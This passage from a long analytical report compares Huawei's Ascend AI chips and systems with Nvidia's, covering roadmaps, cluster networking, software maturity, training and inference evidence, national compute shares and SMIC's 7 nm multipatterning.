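| Ascend 960PR (from Q3) | 8.8 times | 4.4 times | 9.2 times |

The 17-fold gap would therefore last only until the 960DT arrives. The best estimate of the training gap for most of 2027 is about ninefold, since training generally needs more precision than inference. The ratio of 4.4 applies to reading prompts at FP4. The 960PR would be a poor choice for writing answers because it has less bandwidth than an H100. McGuire's figure would also fall by at least half, because the 960PR has a TPP of 32,000, twice that of the 960 in the old plan.

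The 960 may be "ready" before it is on sale. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*, reported that the first large systems built with it would reach the market in the second and third quarters of 2027. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same N+3 manufacturing process as the 950, so Huawei would have to double the 950's FP8 speed without a better process. That probably means putting more silicon in each package, which creates more ways for the package to fail.

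Most of the improvement in the new plan is at FP4. From the 950 to the 970, FP4 speed rises sevenfold, from 2 to 14 PFLOPS, but FP8 speed rises only 3.6 times. Huawei lowered the 970's FP8 target from 4 PFLOPS to 3.6. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) explains that redesigning the chip for short number formats gets more calculations out of the same silicon. The benefit depends on how much AI work can run at such low precision.

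The delay in years varies just as much. The 960DT would match the H100 at FP8 more than four years after Nvidia first shipped the H100. The 960PR would come close to the late-2024 B200 at FP4 after about three years, and the 960DT would pass the B200 in bandwidth after just over two years. Somala and Bye, writing a week after Wang's announcement, still put Huawei about four years behind overall.

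Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, the next version of Rubin, has slipped and now seems likely to arrive in 2028. Epoch AI expects it to have between one and two times Rubin's FP4 speed, which would make it 2.5 to 5 times as fast as the Ascend 970, due the same year. But Nvidia also plans to begin shipping Feynman in 2028. Feynman will use a 1.6 nm-class process and reportedly stack its logic dies, a technique Huawei doesn't expect to bring to its Ascend chips until 2030.

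## Can larger systems and better software make up for weaker chips?

For running AI models, larger systems and better software largely make up for weaker chips. DeepSeek serves a current model on Huawei's Ascend 950, and three or four Ascends can do the work of one Nvidia chip. Training is harder. Several Chinese developers have trained large models on Huawei's chips, but the best-known developers still train mainly on Nvidia's.

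### Why chips sit idle

No single chip can train a leading model, so developers divide the work among many. Each chip handles part of the model or part of the data. The chips must then exchange results before the next step can begin, and they do no useful arithmetic while they wait.

Suppose a training step needs 10 seconds of arithmetic, followed by 5 seconds of communication between chips. Doubling the number of chips cuts the arithmetic to 5 seconds, but if communication still takes 5, the step takes 10 seconds instead of 15, so training is only 1.5 times as fast. Huawei's customers run into this problem sooner than Nvidia's because they need more chips to reach the same total computing power.

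Engineers use model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) to measure how much of a chip's peak speed goes into the model's own calculations. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on Ascend 910C chips. With the open-source settings the team started from, MFU was only 11.67%, and communication took up 52.2% of the chips' running time.

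More chips also mean more breakdowns, and one failed machine can hold up thousands of others. It takes about 17 Ascend 950DTs to match the rated FP8 performance of one Nvidia Rubin. If the two chips are equally reliable, a Huawei cluster will have about 17 times as many chip failures as a Rubin cluster with the same rated performance.

### CloudMatrix, SuperPoD and Nvidia's rack

A scale-up domain is the group of chips connected by a system's fastest links. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips this way in one rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 chips across 16 racks, and its new Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192. The link speeds below come from Epoch AI. The totals are the number of chips multiplied by the specifications in the previous section, assuming the SuperPoD uses the 950DT.

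| | CloudMatrix 384 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | NVL72 (Blackwell) | NVL72 (Rubin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 Ascend 910C | 8,192 Ascend 950DT | 72 B300 | 72 Rubin |
| Available | 2025 | Late 2026 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.4 TB/s | 1 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Network | Full speed between all chips | Layered | Full speed between all chips | Full speed between all chips |
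| Computing power (H100e) | 292 | 4,260 | 182 | 637 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 32,800 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 1,580 TB/s |

In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) judged the newly released CloudMatrix arguably a generation ahead of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system. CloudMatrix had almost twice the computing power at 16 bits, 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth, simply because it had more than five times as many chips. It also drew 4.1 times as much power, or 2.5 times as much per unit of computing power. Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI* overstates this difference, saying that CloudMatrix needs four times as much power for the same throughput.

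CloudMatrix probably also costs more per unit of computing power than Nvidia's rack. At the $8.2 million price that Lockwood lists, it costs about $28,000 per H100-equivalent. Seventy-two B300s at $40,000 each would cost about $16,000 per H100-equivalent, but that leaves out the rest of the rack, so the true difference is smaller.

Huawei's lead over a single Nvidia rack didn't last. One Rubin rack has more than twice CloudMatrix's computing power and almost 30% more memory bandwidth. The SuperPoD is far larger, but its 8,192 chips have only about as much computing power as seven Rubin racks, or 480 Rubin chips. A data centre can easily hold seven racks, so the SuperPoD's advantage is that all its chips share one fast network.

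### Full-speed and layered networks

CloudMatrix's network is non-blocking, which means all 384 chips can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chips they are sending to. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them Huawei employees, report in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server.

Connecting this many chips takes a lot of equipment. CloudMatrix has 48 servers with eight Ascends each, and 112 central switch chips, each with 48 ports, one per server. All the ports are in use, so a larger system would need bigger switches or another layer of them. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back, or 18 per Ascend. Nvidia announced a similar 256-chip system in 2022 but never put it into production, because the optics made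 it too expensive and unreliable and used too much power.

Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for 8,192 chips, so the SuperPoD connects them in layers. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups form the full system. Neighbouring chips have short, direct links, while data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. The advertised 1 TB/s is therefore how fast a chip can send data into the network, not how fast it can send data to any other chip.

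How much this matters depends on bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published this figure.

Bandwidth between chips also falls with distance in Nvidia's systems, but the drop comes at the edge of the rack. A Blackwell chip can send 900 GB/s to the other chips in its rack and only 100 GB/s to chips outside it. Nvidia relies on software to keep the heaviest traffic within the rack.

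### Why mixture-of-experts models suit large systems

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into parts called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, choosing eight of 256 experts in each such layer. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to store and read, which helps when the chips are weak, but the chips must constantly send tokens to one another.

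*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its next major model, shows how fast the links need to be. Its software splits the experts into small groups, so that chips can calculate with one group while the data for the next is on its way. Sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, and the expert performs 6hd operations on it, where h and d are two dimensions of the model. Dividing one by the other gives 2d, which is 6,144 for V4-Pro. Communication can therefore hide completely behind arithmetic if

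C / B ≤ 6,144 operations per byte,

where C is the chip's speed and B is the bandwidth of its links.

By this rule, a 950DT at FP8 needs about 170 GB/s, and a B300 needs about 810 GB/s. The B300 has enough bandwidth inside its rack but not outside it. The 950DT can send six times as much as it needs, so the SuperPoD could lose a lot of bandwidth to congestion and still keep its chips busy on this kind of work. The rule leaves out delays and other traffic, but it suggests a layered network is a reasonable match for slower chips.

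Huawei's approach has a limit. DeepSeek says that more bandwidth brings diminishing returns once the links between chips are fast enough. A better network can stop the chips from waiting for data, but their calculation speed stays the same.

There is good evidence that larger domains help up to a point. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that, on the day DeepSeek released V4, Nvidia's 72-chip rack got up to five times better results than similar chips in groups of eight. The benefit of going from hundreds of chips to thousands is less clear. Zuo and colleagues needed only 160 Ascend chips to give each of DeepSeek-R1's experts its own die, so an 8,192-chip system would mostly run many copies of such a model.

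Splitting individual matrix multiplications across chips suits a layered network less well, because all of those chips must exchange results in every layer of the model. This approach works best in a small group of chips with very fast links. Training can combine both patterns. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a report by China Telecom's AI lab, describes keeping the frequent exchange of model weights inside each SuperPoD and sending only summed-up training corrections between SuperPoDs. On 1,024 processors, this was about 14.5% faster than a more traditional method.

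### CUDA and CANN

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018. Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, and CUDA or CANN turns that description into instructions for the chip. Both include libraries of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices.

Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another.

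The Shenzhen project started at 11.67% utilisation. Its team nearly tripled this to 34.22% by dividing the model differently, coordinating the processors better and rewriting kernels. Zuo and colleagues say CANN makes moving existing models to Ascend "almost friction-free", but the low starting figure suggests that training a new kind of model, at least, is harder.

The project also found that ordinary matrix multiplications kept the Ascend chip's matrix units more than 90% busy. But about a quarter of the computing time went to V4's sparse attention, which picks out the relevant parts of a long text, and during that time the arithmetic units were mostly idle while the chip moved data.

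Developers can also design models to suit the chip. China Telecom's lab found that the 910C is strong in matrix multiplication but weaker in other arithmetic and memory bandwidth. It therefore gave its 285-billion-parameter model 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a similar approach to Huawei's own large model.

Leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find weak points, which Nvidia then fixes in software or in the next chip. Epoch AI expects that Chinese labs could help Huawei in the same way, since they are short of compute and often publish their code.

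On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its main software libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature" and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's software and hardware by 2027 or 2028. Weeks earlier, Epoch AI had written that Huawei's CANN software was years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Both could be right, because DeepSeek's kernels mainly help developers whose models resemble DeepSeek's, and other developers will still have to write many of their own.

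Such a gap can narrow quickly, as it did for AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips. When V4 came out, Shan and colleagues could get only one or two tokens per second per user from AMD's chip. Within 26 days, better software had raised the chip's throughput more than a hundredfold. But Nvidia's software kept improving too, taking its B200 from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks.

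### Running models on Ascend

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix and measured 1,943 tokens per second per 910C when generating answers. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 per H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China. The comparison somewhat favors Huawei, because its figure comes from a controlled test while DeepSeek's is an average from a live service. Even so, the 910C was clearly competitive with a previous-generation Nvidia chip.

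The newest evidence comes from DeepSeek's own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950s handle a substantial part of the traffic for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Over two hours, the typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored most of that text, so the short wait is weak evidence of how fast the chips read new prompts.

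These speeds don't show how many chips the service needs. In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) finds that ratio reasonable for inference, estimating that one GB300 (a B300 in Nvidia's rack system) does the work of 2.9 to 3.3 Ascend 950DTs. This estimate is calculated rather than measured, but it falls, as expected, between Nvidia's twofold lead in memory bandwidth and its fivefold lead in FP8 arithmetic.

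### Training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 is the best-known failure. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, adapted to run on Ascend chips from the first day. Cunningham cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek also used Ascend chips for some of the training, but which part is unclear. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, takes most of the computing power in a final training run. Post-training then refines the model's behaviour, and much of it consists of generating and scoring answers, which is closer to inference.

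Other teams have since post-trained DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that one team used a cluster of 1,000 910Cs. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, calls this a leap but adds that Chinese chipmakers are still struggling with training.

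Several developers say they have gone further and pre-trained models on Chinese chips:

| Model | Developer | Chips | What the developer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 (1.6 trillion parameters) | Meituan, a delivery company | More than 50,000, type undisclosed | Full training run on more than 35 trillion tokens |
| Xing 4 (285 billion) | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910C | Pre-training |
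| Xing 4 (29 billion) | China Telecom | Ascend, number undisclosed | All training |
| JuZhou 1.0, an image generator | University and industry researchers | Sugon K100 | All training |

The details on Xing 4 come from *TeleChat to Xing4*, those on LongCat from Cunningham, and those on JuZhou from *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

LongCat is the most impressive of these, although the model is competent rather than leading. Cunningham estimates that training it took about 10²⁵ operations, using the standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token (6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion). Meituan said its chips had less memory than the H800, which suggests they were Ascend 910Bs or something similar. At 30% utilisation, and allowing for failures and restarts, 50,000 of them would need about 33 days. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier version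 of the model during the run.

Many of Huawei's earlier Ascend chips contain TSMC dies, so a model "trained on domestic chips" was not necessarily trained on chips made in Chinese factories. Training runs on these chips are good evidence about Huawei's designs and software, but not about Chinese manufacturing.

Published utilisation figures suggest that Ascend's disadvantage in training now comes mainly from slower chips rather than idle time. Huawei reported 30% utilisation when training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 chips, and the Shenzhen team reached 34%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300. At those rates, a B300 delivers about 470 TFLOPS (21% of 2,250) and a 910C about 260 (34% of 752), so the Nvidia chip did almost twice as much useful work despite its lower utilisation. The models differ, though, and a well-tuned Nvidia run may do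 much better.

Cunningham estimates a much larger gap, with a GB300 training eight to ten times as fast as a 910C or 950DT. In his example, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, while 50,000 GB300s would take about five. Finishing in five days would require each GB300 to deliver roughly 1,100 TFLOPS, more than twice what Beam's developers achieved. At Beam's rate, the GB300s would be only about four times as fast as the 950DTs. For a skilled developer, the true ratio is probably between four and ten.

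Small inefficiencies grow with the size of the cluster, so success with a few thousand chips doesn't guarantee success with 100,000. China Telecom's lab found that Ascend chips were sitting idle because of delays in the ordinary processors that send them instructions. Fixing this raised training speed by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192.

A bigger test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips, something it reportedly couldn't do with R2. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) cites a Chinese newspaper citing industry sources. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, says the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware.

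### What cheap electricity can and can't do

Patel and colleagues argue that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". Since 2011, China has added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid. Huawei can therefore use more chips and more optical links, even though its system needs 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work. Such a system is hard to justify in the United States, where data centres often wait for power.

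The extra electricity also costs little compared with the hardware. Cunningham gives a figure of 23 megawatts for 42 CloudMatrix systems, or about 550 kilowatts each. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one all year would cost about $385,000, or 5% of the system's purchase price. Electricity for a Blackwell system with the same computing power would cost about $230,000 less.

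The energy penalty may be disappearing for inference. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, and about a third as much as the 910C. The estimate is plausible for generating answers, where memory bandwidth matters most. The 950DT has half the B300's bandwidth, so it would use the same energy per token if it drew about 600 watts, roughly the maximum for Huawei's Atlas 350 card. Nvidia's chips remain much more efficient for training and other work that depends on arithmetic.

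Abundant electricity lets China run every chip it has, including old and inefficient ones, but it doesn't supply more of them.

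## How much computing power does each country produce and own?

In 2026, American companies will supply roughly 20 times as much new AI computing power as Chinese ones. The gap in installed computing power is smaller, about seven to one, because China also uses a lot of foreign hardware.

### Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei produces 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia produces 5.9 million chips. In H100-equivalents (H100e), Huawei's output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei produces about 3.8% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that percentage reaches only 6%.

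Huawei's total can be rebuilt from the number of each chip and its speed on paper:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| All | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 870,000 |

The result is about 1% below Epoch AI's figure, which a slightly higher speed for the 910C would explain. Huawei still gets 38% of the computing power it produces from the 910C, an older chip that depends on foreign memory and makes up 29% of the chips.

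Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. The same mix of chips has about as much bandwidth as 1.2 million H100s, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 21 million for Nvidia. Huawei's total is therefore between 5% and 6% of Nvidia's.

Memory is Huawei's scarcest part, so Epoch AI bases its estimate on how many chips the available memory can fill. The number of 950PRs is simply Huawei's reported shipping plan, but the number of 910Cs takes several steps:

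- Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, with 16 GB in each. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, or about 166 million GB.
- Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 needed about 122 million GB, if 20% of packages failed.
- The remaining 45 million GB or so would be enough for 280,000 chips with 128 GB each, at the same failure rate.
- Smuggled memory met part of the need in 2025, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips.

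The total is sensitive to these assumptions. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, the third step would yield 150,000 chips instead of 280,000. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". But Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026, and it is midway between McGuire's two December 2025 scenarios of one million and two million.

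### Four estimates for 2025

Estimates of China's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. McGuire collected three that date from before the year was over:

- The US Commerce Department said in June that China would make 200,000 AI chips.
- SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to finish 200,000–300,000.
- People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000–400,000.

Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 chips. According to market data, Huawei shipped 812,000 chips in China that year, but these data may not be independent of Epoch AI's estimate.

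The later figures are probably closer to the truth, since the earlier ones were forecasts. SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to hold Huawei back, but Epoch AI estimated that the stockpile was large enough to prevent that in 2025. The estimates may also count different things. A 910C with Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory is a Huawei chip, but the Commerce Department may not have counted it as Chinese-made.

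McGuire used a deliberately high assumption of 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate at the time. He calculated that Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025. With 200,000 chips, it would produce a little over 1% as much. The dispute over the number of chips matters a great deal for judging Huawei's factories and suppliers, but Nvidia is far ahead on any of these counts.

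Huawei's chip production rises by 88% from 2025 to 2026, but its output of computing power rises by only about 73%, because the average chip falls from about 0.63 H100e to 0.59. The 2025 average assumes about two 910Cs for every older 910B, the ratio Epoch AI's memory calculation uses for late 2024 and 2025.

### Google, Amazon, Cambricon and the rest

Comparing only Nvidia and Huawei leaves out other large producers in both countries. The biggest is Google, whose AI chips are called TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100e, twice what Broadcom shipped in the second quarter and more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year.

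If Broadcom only repeats that quarter's shipments in the fourth quarter, it will have shipped about 5 million H100e of TPUs since April. With Nvidia's 23 million, that makes 28 million, not counting chips from Amazon and AMD or TPUs shipped in the first quarter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia and much of the rest to Google and Amazon. If Nvidia also accounts for at least 60% of the computing power added in 2026, the year's total is at most about 38 million H100e.

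On the Chinese side, Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives the number of AI chips shipped in China in 2025:

| Company | Chips shipped | Share of market |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 55.0% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20.3% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 6.6% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4.0% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 2.9% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 2.9% |
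| Hygon | 83,000 | 2.1% |
| MetaX | 66,000 | 1.7% |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | 1.2% |
| Others | 133,000 | 3.0% |

Chinese companies other than Huawei shipped about 828,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei did. If they again ship about as many as Huawei in 2026 and their chips are just as fast, China's total output would be about 1.8 million H100e. If their chips are half as fast, it would be about 1.3 million. The lower figure seems more likely, because Cambricon's best chip of 2025 was only a third as fast as Huawei's 910C. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* that Cambricon expects to sell more than 500,000 of that chip, which would add only about 125,000 H100e.

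By these ranges, American output is 16 to 29 times Chinese output. Epoch AI's ratio of about 25 for Nvidia and Huawei is within that range, so the omissions on the American and Chinese sides roughly cancel out. McGuire's figures showed a somewhat larger American lead because they left out Alibaba, Baidu and the smaller Chinese designers.

Taiwan would rank first by a wide margin if chips were counted by where they are made rather than where they are designed, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI.

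### Who owns the world's AI chips?

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was less than any of the five largest American cloud companies owned: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Google alone had about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), roughly a quarter of the total. This implies that the world had about 20 million H100e and Chinese companies owned a little over 1 million. Stanford HAI gives a lower world total of 17.1 million.

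Epoch AI calculates that the five American companies together owned 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Such shares go out of date quickly, because the chips Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 will together have more computing power than all the AI chips in the world had at the end of 2025.

Estimates of the two countries' shares vary with the method:

| Method | Period | United States | China |
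|---|---|---|---|
| Location of known large clusters | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Ownership of chips sold | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
| Customs and production records | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |

The American lead is five to one in the first row, about fourteen to one in the second and seven to one in the third. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an essay on whether the United States could slow its AI development and keep its lead, gives a ratio of nine to one.

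The customs-based estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, reported in October 2026, is the best guide to how much computing power is physically in each country. It tracks where chips end up and adds the ones China makes itself. Customs records work well for this because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, and exporters then have to declare them (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). 何 also reports that the American share rose to 78% for chips acquired in the first half of 2026.

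China has 18% of the world's AI chips, almost twice its share of computing power, so the average AI chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and to China's reliance on weaker chip models.

### Why ownership gives China 5% and location gives it 10%

Most of the difference comes from chips missing from the ownership data. Epoch AI excludes smuggled chips from China's 5% and separately gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e for them through 2025. They are probably under "Other" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a category that holds a significant minority of the world's computing power.

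The ownership data are based on Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, which covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so they also leave out most Chinese chip designers. If the 828,000 chips that other Chinese companies shipped in 2025 were about as fast as Cambricon's, they would add roughly 200,000 H100e.

Adding both groups to the roughly one million H100e in the ownership data brings China to about 1.9 million, or nearly 10% of the world's stock. The two methods then agree fairly well, but this depends heavily on the smuggling estimate, and the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that estimate.

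Counting by ownership and counting by location also give different results for chips in third countries. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American by ownership but as Malaysian by location. If a Chinese company rents that data centre, neither method counts the computing power as Chinese.

The cluster-based share of 15% is older and less reliable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the underlying dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat its Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses little about its systems. But the dataset also misses many American clusters, so China's true share could be higher or lower than 15%. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) was still using the US figure in June 2026, when it was a year old.

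The largest individual sites differ even more than the national totals. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 must therefore have nearly 1.2 million H100e, about as much as all Chinese companies together owned at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. The difference in size matters most for training, which is easiest when all the chips are in one place.

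### China's official capacity

China's government measures national computing capacity in EFLOPS, each equal to a million TFLOPS. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports a 2025 target of 300 EFLOPS at FP32, a format with 32 bits per number. The target is part of "East Data, West Computing", a state programme that moves data processing from China's crowded east to its west.

The target is measured in FP32. An H100 reaches 67 TFLOPS in ordinary FP32 calculations, so the target equals about 4.5 million H100s. Dividing it by the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOPS would give about 300,000, which is too low by a factor of 15.

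Even the correct conversion doesn't measure China's AI capacity. It gives more than twice the 1.9 million H100e estimated above, probably because the official total includes supercomputers and ordinary servers. These machines can do FP32 calculations but are far slower than AI chips at the short number formats that AI models use.

Official capacity also does not measure how much of the equipment is in use. A data centre with no customers adds as much to the total as a busy one of the same size. Sales data have a similar weakness, since a chip can count as sold months before its buyer switches it on.

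Data centre counts are even less useful. Stanford HAI finds 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, so China would have fewer than 543. But Hanso reports that China had 633 large and "hyperscale" data centres in 2023, not counting smaller ones. The two counts must use different definitions, and neither measures how many AI chips the data centres contain.

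### Spending on data centres

In late 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, according to McGuire. He cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the ratio will reach nine by 2027. The Carnegie Endowment expects the largest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, equal to 2% of US economic output. If the ratio is still seven, the Chinese companies will spend a little under $100 billion.

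The Chinese state could add to that. Tom's Hardware has reported a draft plan for a $295 billion national network of AI data centres, in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese. Even if the government approved the full amount, it would be less than half of what the American companies are spending this year.

McGuire attributes the gap mainly to Chinese companies being unable to buy enough AI chips to fill more data centres. That is probably a large part of it, but the companies also have less revenue to justify the expense. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. With unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, Chinese companies would surely invest more, but they might not match American spending.

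A dollar also seems to buy less computing power in China. Epoch AI estimates Horinger's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. If the large American companies get 71% of the 28–38 million H100e that American designers produce in 2026, their $670 billion in spending comes to $25,000–34,000 per H100e. The comparison is rough because Horinger uses Huawei's older chips and some of the American money pays for buildings that will open later, but it suggests that a sevenfold gap in spending can produce a wider gap in computing power.

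### What a 41% or 90% domestic share means

Several estimates show Chinese companies taking over their home market, but they start from very different levels:

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese share of AI chips shipped | 41% | No figure |
| Chinese share of AI server market (TrendForce, June 2026) | 66% | 79% |
| Nvidia's share of AI chip market (Bernstein) | 40% | 8% |

The TrendForce figures, reported in Deng (2026), *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, include chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. By August, TrendForce expected the Chinese share to reach 90%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that his company's share was already zero, although some of its chips still arrive unofficially.

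The 41% figure is probably too low for powerful AI chips. It implies that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million chips to China in 2025, almost half of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI estimates it sold worldwide. The total for China may include weaker cards that Epoch AI doesn't count.

A share of chips shipped also doesn't account for large differences in speed. Nvidia led the Chinese market in units in 2025, yet Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken it as China's leading source of computing power. Both can be true because Nvidia's H20 has only about a fifth of the speed of Huawei's 910C at FP16.

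China's supply of AI chips can also shrink while the domestic share rises, as in the first section's example. TrendForce expects Chinese companies to ship at least 83% more high-end AI chips in 2026. If shipments of all Chinese chips, 1.64 million in the 2025 data, grew by 83%, they would reach 3 million. If those made up 90% of the market, buyers in China would receive about 3.3 million chips, 17% fewer than in 2025. The chips' total computing power might still grow, because many of the new Ascends would replace much slower H20s.

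Chinese designers will produce computing power equivalent to 1.3–1.8 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, or 3–6% of the world total for that year. If no foreign chips reached China, its share of the world's new computing power would fall to that range, from an average of about 10% since 2022.

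## What limits China's output of AI chips?

In 2026 the scarcest part of a Chinese AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SMIC can probably make more logic dies than Chinese memory makers can supply with HBM, though estimates of SMIC's capacity vary so widely that the surplus could be large or small. SMIC and the memory makers both depend on imported machines, so new export controls could reduce the output of either.

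### Printing 7 nm circuits without EUV

SMIC makes the Ascend 950's logic dies on N+3, its third 7 nm-class process, using DUV lithography. A DUV machine can print parallel lines as close as about 80 nm apart in a single pass. The tightest wires on N+3 are only 32.5 nm apart, according to a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*).

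More exposures are only part of the answer. On its tightest layers, SMIC appears to multiply lines that it has already printed. For the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, the process works roughly like this:

1. The DUV machine prints lines 128 nm apart.
2. The fab coats the lines with a thin film and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls for each one, 64 nm apart.
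3. The fab coats and etches again, using those walls as the new lines. The result is a set of lines 32 nm apart.
4. Further exposures cut the lines to length and remove the ones the circuit doesn't need.

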